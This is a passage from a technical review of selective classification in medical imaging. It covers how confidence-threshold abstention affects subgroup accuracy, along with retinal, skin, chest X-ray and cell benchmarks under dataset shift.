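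A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] ÷ [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)]

At τ = 0 this is the ordinary accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the margins are symmetric about their mean μ and that F is *left-log-concave*, meaning that ln F is concave everywhere to the left of μ. Equivalently, if f is the density of the margin, the ratio f ÷ F never rises from the far left to the mean. The normal distribution meets both conditions.

Proposition 1 then says that accuracy without abstention settles the direction of change:

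- if A(0) ≥ ½, A(τ) never falls as τ rises;
- if A(0) < ½, A(τ) never rises as τ rises.

Conversely, if the rule holds for a symmetric distribution and for every copy of it shifted left or right, the distribution must be left-log-concave.

When the threshold rises slightly, the model abstains on a few more errors and a few more correct answers, and accuracy improves if it loses a larger fraction of the errors. Per unit of threshold, the fraction of errors lost is f(−τ) ÷ F(−τ), and the fraction of correct answers lost is f(τ) ÷ [1 − F(τ)]. By symmetry, the second fraction equals f(2μ − τ) ÷ F(2μ − τ), so both are values of the ratio f ÷ F, one at −τ and the other at 2μ − τ. When μ is positive, −τ is further left, where the ratio is at least as large, so the model loses errors at least as fast as correct answers. When μ is negative, the order of the two points reverses and the model loses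 correct answers faster. If one of the points lies to the right of the mean, its mirror image on the left has the same density and a smaller F, so the comparison still holds. For a symmetric distribution, the mean is positive exactly when accuracy is above one half.

Take two groups whose margins follow normal distributions with variance 1, one with mean 1 and the other with mean −0.5.

| Threshold τ | Same threshold as a softmax probability | Accuracy, mean 1 | Coverage, mean 1 | Accuracy, mean −0.5 | Coverage, mean −0.5 |
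|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 84% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 91% | 76% | 24% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 96% | 52% | 18% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 99% | 16% | 9% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96% in the first group but lowers it from 31% to 18% in the second. In the second group, the correct answers are in the thin right-hand tail of the distribution, and the threshold removes answers from that tail first.

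Suppose the second group makes up one case in twenty. Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 93% as the threshold goes from 0 to 1, so the clinic sees only an improvement. But the second group's share of the accepted errors grows from 19% to 42%, and it reaches 72% at a threshold of 2.

Jones and colleagues compare each group with a *group-agnostic reference*, which keeps the overall numbers of accepted correct answers and errors the same but ignores group membership in selecting them. In this example, the threshold of 1 accepts 59% of all correct answers and 20% of all errors. If those rates had applied to the small group, its accuracy would have risen from 31% to 57%.

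Under the stated conditions, abstention raises an error rate that is already above one half. A group whose accuracy starts above one half improves, but it can still fall further behind. For example, a group with a mean margin of 0.2 goes from 58% to 65% accuracy over the same step, but its gap to the first group widens from 26 points to 31.

CelebA fits the rule, since its worst group starts with accuracy below 50% and gets worse. Waterbirds fits less well, because its worst group starts at 60% and should improve steadily, but its curve is uneven. This suggests that real margins can break the theorem's conditions. The ten scans with one error ranked first also broke them, because their accuracy was 80% and stricter thresholds still raised the risk. The theorem also doesn't cover heavy-tailed margins. If margins follow Student's t distribution, extreme errors become rare so slowly that a strict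 enough threshold eventually lowers accuracy even in a well-served group.

### Training for the worst group

If accuracy without abstention matters this much, it makes sense to equalize it across groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this with *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had developed on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest average loss, rather than the average loss over all examples as in ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

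At first, this did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, leaving the algorithm almost nothing to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. They also added a term C ÷ √n to the loss of a group with n examples, so that the algorithm would give small groups more weight. With the strong penalty and this term, worst-group accuracy reached 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy was 3.6 and 1.4 points lower, respectively, than with standard training.

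When Jones and colleagues applied a confidence threshold to models trained in this way, groups that started with the same accuracy improved at roughly the same rate. In their account for the Stanford AI Lab, they acknowledge that the method requires knowing the relevant groups in advance and labeling every training example with its group. It therefore offers little protection against a cue that nobody has noticed.

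### Calibration within each group

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) responded by proposing a constraint on the score. They require *calibration by group*, meaning that among the cases in any group to which the model assigns a probability r of disease, a share r must have the disease. They proved that accuracy then starts above one half in every group and rises with the threshold, however the margins are distributed. This is because a stricter threshold discards the predictions with the lowest stated chance of being right, and calibration makes that stated chance accurate in each group.

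To approach this condition, they fit a separate classifier to each group on top of shared features, and penalize features that lead those classifiers to different answers. They measured precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. On the chest X-rays, the gap in precision between patients with and without a support device, taken over all coverages, was 0.064 after standard training and 0.031 with their method. Group DRO widened it to 0.080. But on CelebA, group DRO cut the gap from 0.094 to 0.018, close to the new method's 0.013.

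These findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues because the two teams define groups differently. Bu and colleagues put all patients with a device in one group, sick or healthy. Jones and colleagues also split them by true diagnosis, so a group's accuracy is its recall, the share of a given class that the model finds. Missing a patient's effusion lowers recall but does not affect precision.

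Good calibration does not prevent errors from concentrating in a group defined by its diagnosis. If 100 patients without a drain have X-rays that look alike, and ten of them have an early effusion, the best available answer is to call all 100 healthy with a confidence of 0.9. That score is perfectly calibrated, but the model is wrong about all ten sick patients, and every threshold up to 0.9 accepts those errors. Low accuracy in such a group therefore doesn't prove that the confidence score is bad, because the images may lack the information needed to tell the patients apart. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird is visible, and the large gains from group DRO show that much of the failure came from training.

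### Medical groups without a planted cue

The datasets of Jones and colleagues all contain a strong, known cue, and results are milder where researchers divide patients only by age or sex. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a network to sort about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions into eight classes and compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. With standard training, setting aside the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy in both groups and narrowed the gap between them. The model made more mistakes in one group, but it was usually less certain about those mistakes.

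The same experiment counts against the advice to equalize accuracy first. When Mehta and colleagues trained on equal numbers from each age group, the accuracy gap without abstention shrank, but it grew as they filtered out uncertain cases, and overall accuracy started lower. Group DRO did not reliably give fair uncertainty either. For rare classes such as dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, filtering slightly widened the gap. Equal accuracy at full coverage therefore does not guarantee equal benefit from abstention. This is consistent with the theorem, because two groups with the same accuracy can have differently shaped margin distributions.

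The size of the disparity also depends on which uncertainty score is used. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) found that uncertainty measures with similar overall performance affected racial groups and scanner types unequally, and that the variance of the predictions produced the smallest disparities.

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It compares a new method, MedCertAIn, with an existing model using selective AUROC, a version of diagnostic AUC that takes abstention into account. Selective AUROC rose in every age and sex group, from 0.559 to 0.723 among patients aged 18 to 45 and from 0.631 to 0.863 among those over 60. But the gap between these two age groups almost doubled, from 0.072 to 0.140.

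*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) traces the harm to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups. The model abstains more often on these groups, so their members lose whatever help its predictions would have given. The problem in CelebA is different. The model is too confident about blond men, as it is about untreated patients, so it abstains too rarely when it gets them wrong. Lowering the threshold might help groups with high uncertainty, but groups with overconfident predictions need a different score or a different model. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention lowered error rates but not the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups.

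Work on skin lesions supports the explanation based on misleading cues. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) compared five uncertainty methods and a baseline, and found their rankings good enough to support referral. The methods largely agreed on which images were difficult, and they flagged ambiguous cases but not systematically misleading ones. The paper calls this failure to flag misleading cases a limit that no choice of threshold can fix. Agreement between methods is therefore weak reassurance, since they can all miss the same errors.

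Two chest X-ray audits from 2026 looked at missed diagnoses. One of them, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when a clinic turns disease scores into yes-or-no decisions. It found that group DRO alone did not remove the misses in rare subgroups, and that which patients were missed depended jointly on the finding, the subgroup and the decision threshold.

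*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for poorly served subgroups without naming them in advance, and several of those it found were characterized by support devices. In one, the model classified 91% of all cases and 98% of the healthy ones correctly, but it detected only 15% of the diseased ones. Sensitivity was about as low among men with a high body-mass index, so devices do not fully explain the problem. The model's accuracy on diseased patients in these subgroups is far below one-half. If their margins are roughly bell-shaped, a stricter confidence threshold would send some of these patients to a radiologist, but the error rate among the rest would be even higher.

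## Retinal screening: severe cases that are easy and a foreign clinic that misleads

When training data leaves out a kind of patient altogether, the effect on abstention depends on which kind is missing. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested two such gaps in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can lead to blindness. When they withheld the most severe cases from training, most networks still recognized the majority of them, and referring the uncertain cases usually removed most of the remaining errors. When they trained networks on American eyes and tested them on Indian ones, diagnosis seemed to improve, but for some methods referral hardly reduced the error rate.

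### Photographs from two countries

The RETINA benchmark combines two public collections of retinal photographs. EyePACS, from the United States, has 35,126 training images, 10,906 validation images and 42,670 test images. APTOS, from India, has 733 validation images and 2,929 test images. The APTOS images come from different patients and cameras, and they are noisier, with blur, dark backgrounds and odd effects around the edge of the retina.

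Experts graded the retinopathy in every eye as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative). Band and colleagues merged these grades into two classes, here called healthy (grades 0 and 1) and diseased (grades 2 to 4). International guidelines recommend that patients see an eye specialist from grade 2 onward. About 19% of the EyePACS test images show diseased eyes. In APTOS, 41% do (1,487 of 3,662), according to the counts in Mardhani (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

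### Twelve methods and one score

All six methods start from the same 50-layer image network. The simplest is an ordinary, deterministic network. Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, averages predictions over random deletions of units. Mean-field variational inference, or MFVI, gives each weight its own bell-shaped distribution and averages predictions over networks drawn from these distributions. The other three methods are related to MFVI: a radial version that draws the weights differently, a rank-1 version that confines the uncertainty to a few multipliers per layer, and a function-space version that works with distributions over the network's outputs. The team trained every single model six times and built an ensemble of three networks for each method. They chose the settings by diagnostic AUC on American validation images.

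The confidence score is based on *predictive entropy*, the entropy of the average predicted probabilities. With two classes, disease probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 count as equally certain. Predictive entropy combines the uncertainty of each network's prediction with the disagreement between networks. If every sampled network predicts 0.5, each prediction is uncertain. If half predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95, each prediction is fairly certain, but the networks disagree. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the entropy is the same. The deterministic network makes only one prediction, so its entropy cannot reflect disagreement.

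For each referral rate, the experimenters removed that share of the test images, starting with the highest entropy, and measured performance on the rest. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure in the benchmark's predecessor, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, and expected both accuracy and diagnostic AUC to rise with the referral rate. Because the rate applies separately to each test set, the procedure tests how well entropy ranks the cases, not whether a threshold chosen in one country would suit another.

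### Severe disease looks like more of the same

For the first task, Severity Shift, Band and colleagues removed all eyes graded 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative) from the training data, which left 33,545 images. They then tested the networks on 3,524 such cases, combining the eyes they had removed with those already in the test set.

These cases lie beyond the range of the training data, but most of them are easy. Severe retinopathy has many of the same signs as moderate retinopathy, only stronger, so a network that can tell moderate disease from none has clearer evidence in a severe case. Some signs, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, occur only in advanced disease, but a network often doesn't need them. Its greater confidence in these cases is mostly justified, as it was with the 7 in brighter ink.

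The first two numeric columns give diagnostic AUC, first on the familiar grades alone and then with the severe eyes added. The remaining columns give accuracy on the severe eyes at three referral rates. The severe eyes are all diseased, so accuracy on them equals sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the network finds.

| Method | AUC, grades 0–2 | AUC, all grades | Severe eyes found, no referral | Half referred | 70% referred |
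|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 82.0% | 86.3% | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| MC dropout | 89.2% | 92.0% | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| MFVI | 81.3% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Rank-1 | 81.6% | 85.8% | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Radial | 76.9% | 82.2% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

AUC requires both healthy and diseased eyes, so we can't compute it on the severe cases alone, but we can estimate it from the combined set. The combined AUC is an average over about 6,250 moderate eyes and 3,524 severe ones. For the deterministic network, this implies an AUC of about 94% for telling severe eyes from healthy ones, compared with 82% for moderate eyes. For MC dropout, the AUC for severe eyes is about 97%. Adding the severe cases raises the overall AUC because they are easier, although the networks do no better on the moderate ones.

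Without referral, the deterministic network misses about 900 of the 3,524 severe eyes. Referring the less certain half leaves about 120 misses among the remaining 1,762 eyes, and referring 70% leaves about 15 among 1,057. MC dropout misses about 480 without referral and about nine after referring half. The radial networks improve much less. Their results varied widely between training runs, but their average starting accuracy is close to one half, where the margin theorem predicts little change.

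Band and colleagues also plotted the entropy of right and wrong answers for each grade. For the deterministic network, MFVI and rank-1, many of the wrong answers on severe eyes had entropy near zero, which means these models missed the diagnosis with high confidence.

The referral rates in the table are also more favorable than a clinic could achieve, because referring half of the severe eyes requires knowing which eyes are severe. With a single threshold for all patients, a network might refer far fewer of them, since its predictions are often less uncertain for severe eyes than for ordinary ones. Under MC dropout, a severe eye had only a 35% chance of having higher entropy than an eye from the familiar grades. The radial ensemble gave severe eyes the higher entropy 80% of the time, but it classified only 54% of them correctly, so much of its uncertainty was warranted. Referring every eye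 unlike the training data would catch all the misses, but under MC dropout it would also send doctors about 3,000 severe eyes that the network had classified correctly.

### Better diagnosis, worse referral

For the second task, Country Shift, the networks trained on all grades of American eyes and then classified the Indian test images.

| Method and test images | AUC, no referral | AUC, half referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, half referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
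|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, US | 87.4% | 91.1% | 94.9% | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Deterministic, India | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout, US | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| MC dropout, India | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| MFVI, US | 83.3% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| MFVI, India | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

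Before any cases are referred, every method has a higher diagnostic AUC on Indian eyes than on American ones. Britain's National Health Service requires such systems to reach at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared. Only the MC dropout methods met this standard on American eyes, while essentially all the methods met it on Indian ones. Band and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at these figures might conclude the networks were ready for use in India.

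On the home data, when doctors take the 70% of eyes with the highest entropy, the deterministic network's error rate on the rest falls from 11.4% to 3.5%. In India it rises from 13.8% to 14.6%, or about 128 errors among the 879 remaining eyes. Referring 70% at random would leave about 121 errors. The difference is well within the variation between training runs, so entropy did no better than chance at picking which eyes to refer in India.

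MC dropout was the best single method on the American data, where referral reduced its error rate from 9.1% to 1.9%. In India, the same amount of referral reduced it only from 13.2% to 11.8%. MFVI had one of the lowest AUCs on the American data, but its error rate in India fell from 15.9% to 7.3%. An Indian clinic that chose its method by the American results would have picked MC dropout and had a higher error rate after referral than with MFVI.

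### Accuracy of 88% with an AUC of one half

The deterministic network's AUC in India falls from 92.2% to 55.4%, close to random guessing, while its accuracy barely changes. A hypothetical clinic shows how both can happen. It examines 120 healthy and 80 diseased eyes, and the network assigns each eye one of three probabilities of disease.

| Predicted probability of disease | Confidence | Healthy eyes | Diseased eyes | Errors |
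|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Without referral, accuracy is 90% and diagnostic AUC is 0.89, because 60 of the diseased eyes score above every healthy one. If the clinic refers the less confident half, those 60 eyes go to the doctor, since a probability of 0.7 is less certain than one of 0.02. The clinic keeps the 88 healthy and 12 diseased eyes in the first row. The network calls them all healthy with the same confidence, so its scores no longer separate diseased eyes from healthy ones and AUC falls to 0.5, although accuracy is still 88%. Error AUROC for the whole clinic is 0.44, slightly worse than a random ranking.

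If "healthy" and "diseased" are swapped throughout the example, all of these figures stay the same. The clinic would then keep 88 diseased and 12 healthy eyes and call them all diseased. The confident errors would be false alarms instead of missed disease, which is very different for patients.

The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, helps to tell these situations apart. When AUC is near one half, this area is close to the share of diseased eyes, so it would be about 0.12 in the original example and 0.88 in the swapped one. For the deterministic network in India, the area was 89.7% without referral and averaged 92.3% across all referral rates. The average would have been much lower if the retained eyes had been mostly healthy at the higher rates. The network's most confident errors in India were therefore probably healthy eyes that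 it called diseased. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist needlessly, which is usually less serious than a missed diagnosis, so the fall in AUC makes the danger look greater than it probably was.

A fall in AUC does not prove that the ranking of errors is bad. In the severity experiment, when the radial ensemble referred half of the eyes, its AUC on the familiar grades fell from 81.3% to 66.3%, but its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 95.1%. Referral had removed most of the errors, and those that remained were probably missed disease, since the precision–recall area also fell. Band and colleagues point out that at high referral rates a network has to refer cases on which it is confident and correct, which can lower AUC. For the deterministic network in India, the lack of improvement in accuracy is clearer evidence of a ranking failure than the fall in AUC.

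### How much the class mix explains

APTOS has about twice EyePACS's share of diseased eyes, so the difference in class mix is an obvious possible explanation for the results. Band and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 images from APTOS, with repeats, to match the proportions of the five grades in EyePACS. AUC without referral rose further, so the class mix in APTOS did not explain why diagnosis had looked good there. AUC after referral improved slightly, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on EyePACS, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The researchers concluded that other differences, such as equipment or patient demographics, must contribute.

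The small effect on AUC is not surprising, because AUC compares diseased eyes with healthy ones and, at a fixed referral threshold, does not depend on how many there are of each. The mix affects AUC only indirectly here, because keeping the referral rate fixed requires a different threshold when the mix changes. Accuracy depends on the mix directly, but the rebalancing experiment reports only AUC, so it does not show how much of the accuracy gap the mix explains. Resampling also cannot correct for doctors in the two countries grading the same eye differently.

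### The same Indian eyes in a second laboratory

Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, trained networks on EyePACS and tested them on eyes from four countries. The table gives diagnostic AUC before referral and after referring the half of the eyes with the highest entropy.

| Test images | Deterministic | MC dropout | MFVI |
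|---|---|---|---|
| United States (EyePACS) | 95.0% → 97.4% | 95.7% → 98.4% | 94.8% → 97.6% |
| Finland (hospital data) | 93.9% → 96.4% | 94.4% → 97.3% | 93.4% → 96.8% |
| France (Messidor-2) | 95.9% → 99.1% | 96.9% → 99.7% | 96.7% → 99.4% |
| India (APTOS) | 95.5% → 88.8% | 95.2% → 86.2% | 95.6% → 85.2% |

Referral raised AUC for all ten methods on Finnish and French eyes and lowered it on Indian ones, so testing in a foreign country does not by itself explain the fall. MFVI, which did well on Indian eyes in RETINA, was among the worst in this comparison, so its earlier success may have depended on the details of training. Networks trained on the Finnish images also mostly lost AUC on APTOS, which suggests that the APTOS collection itself contributes to the problem. Jaskari and colleagues do not report accuracy for this task, so their results do not show whether the error rate among the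 accepted eyes also failed to improve.

They also trained networks to predict all five grades, and measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each mistake by the square of the number of grades it is off by. Referral by entropy now helped on APTOS, where the deterministic network's kappa rose from 83.1 to 94.8 out of 100 when it referred half of the eyes. On the Finnish eyes, kappa fell from 67.5 to 47.6. Kappa, like AUC, can fall just because referral leaves little variety in the grades, so this drop does not prove that the errors were confident. But the gain on APTOS is good evidence that entropy can rank these photographs at least partly.

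Jaskari and colleagues also derived a score for the grading task from the classifier's expected risk under the kappa measure, using an idea similar to Chow's rule. With half of the eyes referred, this score had the opposite effect, raising the deterministic network's kappa to 81.4 on Finnish eyes but lowering it to 66.5 on APTOS, so neither score worked best in every clinic.

The team suspects that inconsistent grading causes part of the problem. Doctors have no standard grade for an eye that has already been treated, so the same condition may receive different labels. When a photograph is poor, a grader may rely on the patient's age or type of diabetes. Some of the network's confident "errors" may therefore be disagreements with a doubtful label.

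Mardhani's experiment shows that a network can abstain sensibly on APTOS if it is trained on APTOS. The experiment trained only a small SNGP-style output layer on top of fixed features from RETFound, a large network already trained on retinal photographs. The model missed three diseased eyes in 366 APTOS images. Referring the 73 cases with the highest entropy caught all three, though three errors is a small number for judging how well entropy ranks cases.

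The same model failed on DDR, a larger retinal collection. It missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes, and 519 of those misses remained among about 1,500 accepted cases after it referred the most uncertain fifth. Referring a fifth at random would have left about 493. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 59.9% to 61.5%, because referral removed more than half of the false alarms. Mardhani had an earlier warning than Band and colleagues did, since diagnostic AUC on DDR was only 0.58 before any referral. A model trained on DDR itself, with a Bayesian output layer, missed 129 diseased eyes, and 72 of those misses remained after the same amount of referral.

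### Tuning and preprocessing

Band and colleagues selected their main models without using Indian images. In a second round, they still trained only on American images but chose the settings on a balanced mix of American and Indian validation images. The table gives the AUC on Indian test images, averaged over all referral rates.

| Method | Tuned on US images | Tuned on US and Indian images |
|---|---|---|
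| Deterministic | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| MC dropout | 79.7% | 86.1% |
| Function-space | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Radial | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| MFVI | 88.7% | 84.3% |

A few hundred labelled images from the new country can therefore help a good deal even if no network trains on them, but the benefit varies by method. The deterministic network hardly gained, and MFVI did worse, although the difference could be chance. The radial method improved on the new country's images, but its average AUC on images from the home country fell from 87.9% to 82.0%.

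Preparing the photographs differently can matter as much. Before training, the team evened out the lighting by subtracting the average color around each pixel, using a Gaussian window with a width of 10 pixels. Widening the window to 15 pixels barely changed the AUC of the ensemble of deterministic networks in India before referral, from 94.2% to 94.1%. With 70% of eyes referred, however, its AUC was 67.4% at 10 pixels, 82.2% at 15 and 51.1% at 30, while the MC dropout ensemble stayed near 60% at every width. A developer who compared the 10- and 15-pixel windows by AUC before referral would have had no reason to prefer either.

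### A threshold fixed at home

All of these experiments set the referral rate separately for each test set. A clinic more often fixes a threshold once and keeps it. American networks used in India could then make fewer referrals than at home, because an Indian eye had higher entropy than an American one only 38% of the time under both MC dropout and the deterministic network.

Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, tested a fixed threshold. They trained three networks to sort retinal photographs from two hospitals in Bangladesh into nine classes, eight of them diseases, and averaged the networks' probabilities. They removed 942 of the 5,318 photographs because each had an exact copy filed under another diagnosis. They set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability to reach 95% accuracy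 on validation images from the same hospitals, and applied it unchanged to two other collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

| Test images | Accuracy, all answered | Coverage at fixed threshold | Accuracy among answered | Error AUROC | Largest coverage with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospitals | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% | 0.874 | 100% |
| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% | 0.753 | 52% |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% | 0.680 | 14% |

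The model abstained more often on the new images, as it should, and abstaining raised its accuracy on both collections. But a clinic expecting one wrong answer in twenty would have gotten about one in seven on JSIEC and one in three on RFMiD.

The last two columns help to separate a bad threshold from a bad ranking. Resetting the threshold would have helped considerably on JSIEC, where the classifier could have reached 90% accuracy while still answering half of the cases. On RFMiD, it could have reached that accuracy only by limiting its answers to the 14% of images it was most confident about. The classifier made more errors on RFMiD than on JSIEC, and its confidence was also worse at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

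Many of the errors on RFMiD were predictions of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, although none of the test images had a glaucoma label. When the team compared only the probabilities for glaucoma, myopia and a healthy eye, the networks called 56% of healthy RFMiD eyes glaucoma. Limiting the possible answers to the seven classes present raised error AUROC to 0.834 and coverage at 90% accuracy from 14% to 52%. A clinic could not rule out glaucoma in this way, but the comparison shows how much one type of mistake can damage the ranking.

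Sourav and colleagues also tried to correct for the class mix by estimating the new class proportions from unlabelled images and adjusting the probabilities to match. This cut excess AURC from 0.068 to 0.041 on JSIEC but raised it from 0.166 to 0.178 on RFMiD. As in RETINA, the class mix seems to be only part of the problem.

A separate test on REFUGE, a glaucoma collection with 720 healthy and 80 diseased eyes, examined the diagnostic threshold rather than the abstention threshold. The team had added a fourth network that examines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A threshold that correctly classified 90% of healthy eyes in the home validation images did so for only 26% in REFUGE, producing about 530 false alarms. The ranking was much less affected, with a diagnostic AUC of 0.885. A threshold chosen on REFUGE's own labelled images could have correctly classified 90% of the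 healthy eyes and still detected 70% of the glaucoma cases.

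## Skin lesions, chest X-rays, cells and lung nodules: where confident errors lie

Withholding severe disease from training did limited harm in the retinal experiments, because severe eyes mostly show stronger versions of signs already present in the training data. The harm was much greater when Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) withheld certain skin lesions in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. Many of the withheld benign lesions look like the malignant ones in the training data, and AURC rose from about 0.5% to 49%. They also built SF-Visuals, a viewer that shows where confident errors lie in a network's feature space and displays the corresponding images.

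### Four image collections and three kinds of change

The study applies the protocol of FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, to medical images. The experimenters simulated a change of clinic or equipment (an *acquisition shift*) by leaving one source of images out of training and testing on it. They simulated unseen forms of a disease (a *manifestation shift*) by leaving out certain types of lesion.

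| Images | Task | Source kept out | Lesions kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from four public collections | Benign or malignant | Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, or Hospital Clínic in Barcelona | Keratosis-like lesions (benign) and actinic keratosis (labelled malignant) |
| Chest X-rays, from CheXpert, NIH and MIMIC | Findings that all three collections label | NIH, or CheXpert | – |
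| Cells under a fluorescence microscope | Genetic treatment of the cells | 10 of 51 batches | – |
| Lung nodules on CT scans | Benign or malignant | – | Nodules with spiky edges, or with a low texture rating |

In all four collections they also corrupted images by changing the brightness, blurring, stretching or adding noise, at several strengths (a *corruption shift*).

Besides the maximum softmax probability and entropy, they tested three scores based on MC dropout and several that require extra training. ConfidNet is an additional network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier to treat each prediction as a bet, lets it hold back part of the stake, and uses the amount held back as a score. DeVries and Taylor's method, designed to detect unfamiliar images, trains the network to output its own confidence.

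The table gives AURC in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | Condition | Maximum softmax | The same with MC dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Familiar | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| | Corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
| | Another clinic | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.882 |
| | Unseen lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
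| Chest X-rays | Familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| | Corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| | Another source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Cells | Familiar | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| | Corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| | New batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules | Familiar | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| | Corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 7.50 | 8.95 | 9.41 |
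| | Unseen nodule types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

No score beat the maximum softmax probability in every condition. MC dropout came closest, with a lower AURC in eight of the thirteen rows and a higher one only on corrupted cells. In the other four rows, all for skin, it matched the baseline to every printed digit. Dropout probably had no effect on the skin network's predictions, so these rows are weak evidence on whether it can help with skin lesions.

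The trained scores were less dependable. ConfidNet improved on softmax for familiar lung nodules but nearly doubled AURC on new batches of cells. Combining Deep Gamblers training with MC dropout gave the best results on familiar images in three of the four collections, including an AURC of 7.46% on cells, but it did worse than plain softmax on corrupted X-rays and unseen nodule types.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, had found much the same without introducing any shifts. They compared nine scores on six collections, including colon tissue, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, and none consistently outperformed softmax. Error AUROC was above 0.75 on every collection, but at a false-alarm rate of 20% the scores still missed a large share of errors.

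Bernhardt and colleagues used error AUROC so that differences in accuracy would not affect the comparison. In their tests, averaging several networks made predictions more accurate but did not reliably improve how well confidence scores ranked correct predictions above errors. Bungert and colleagues used AURC, as FD-Shifts does. Softmax was hard to beat in both benchmarks, so this conclusion does not depend on the choice of measure.

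### What an AURC of 49.3% can mean

The choice matters more for interpreting the result on unseen skin lesions. An AURC of 49.3% could come from a very inaccurate classifier with a good ranking, or from a more accurate one with a terrible ranking. If e is the error rate with every case answered, then for a large test set AURC equals

- e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) if confidence ranks every error last;
- e if it ranks cases at random;
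- e − e ln e if it ranks every error first.

Setting each expression equal to 49.3% gives the error rate that goes with it.

| Ranking | Error rate | AURC with a perfect ranking | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors last | 81% | 49.3% | 0 |
| Random | 49% | 14.9% | 34.4 points |
| All errors first | 18% | 1.8% | 47.5 points |

The classifier's error rate on the unseen lesion types was therefore at least 18%. On familiar lesions its AURC was 0.544%, so its error rate there was at most about 10%, even if its confidence scores ranked the cases perfectly. Accuracy must have been lower on the unseen types, however the confidence scores changed. If the scores still ranked cases better than random, the error rate on the unseen types was above 49%, which is about as bad as flipping a coin or worse.

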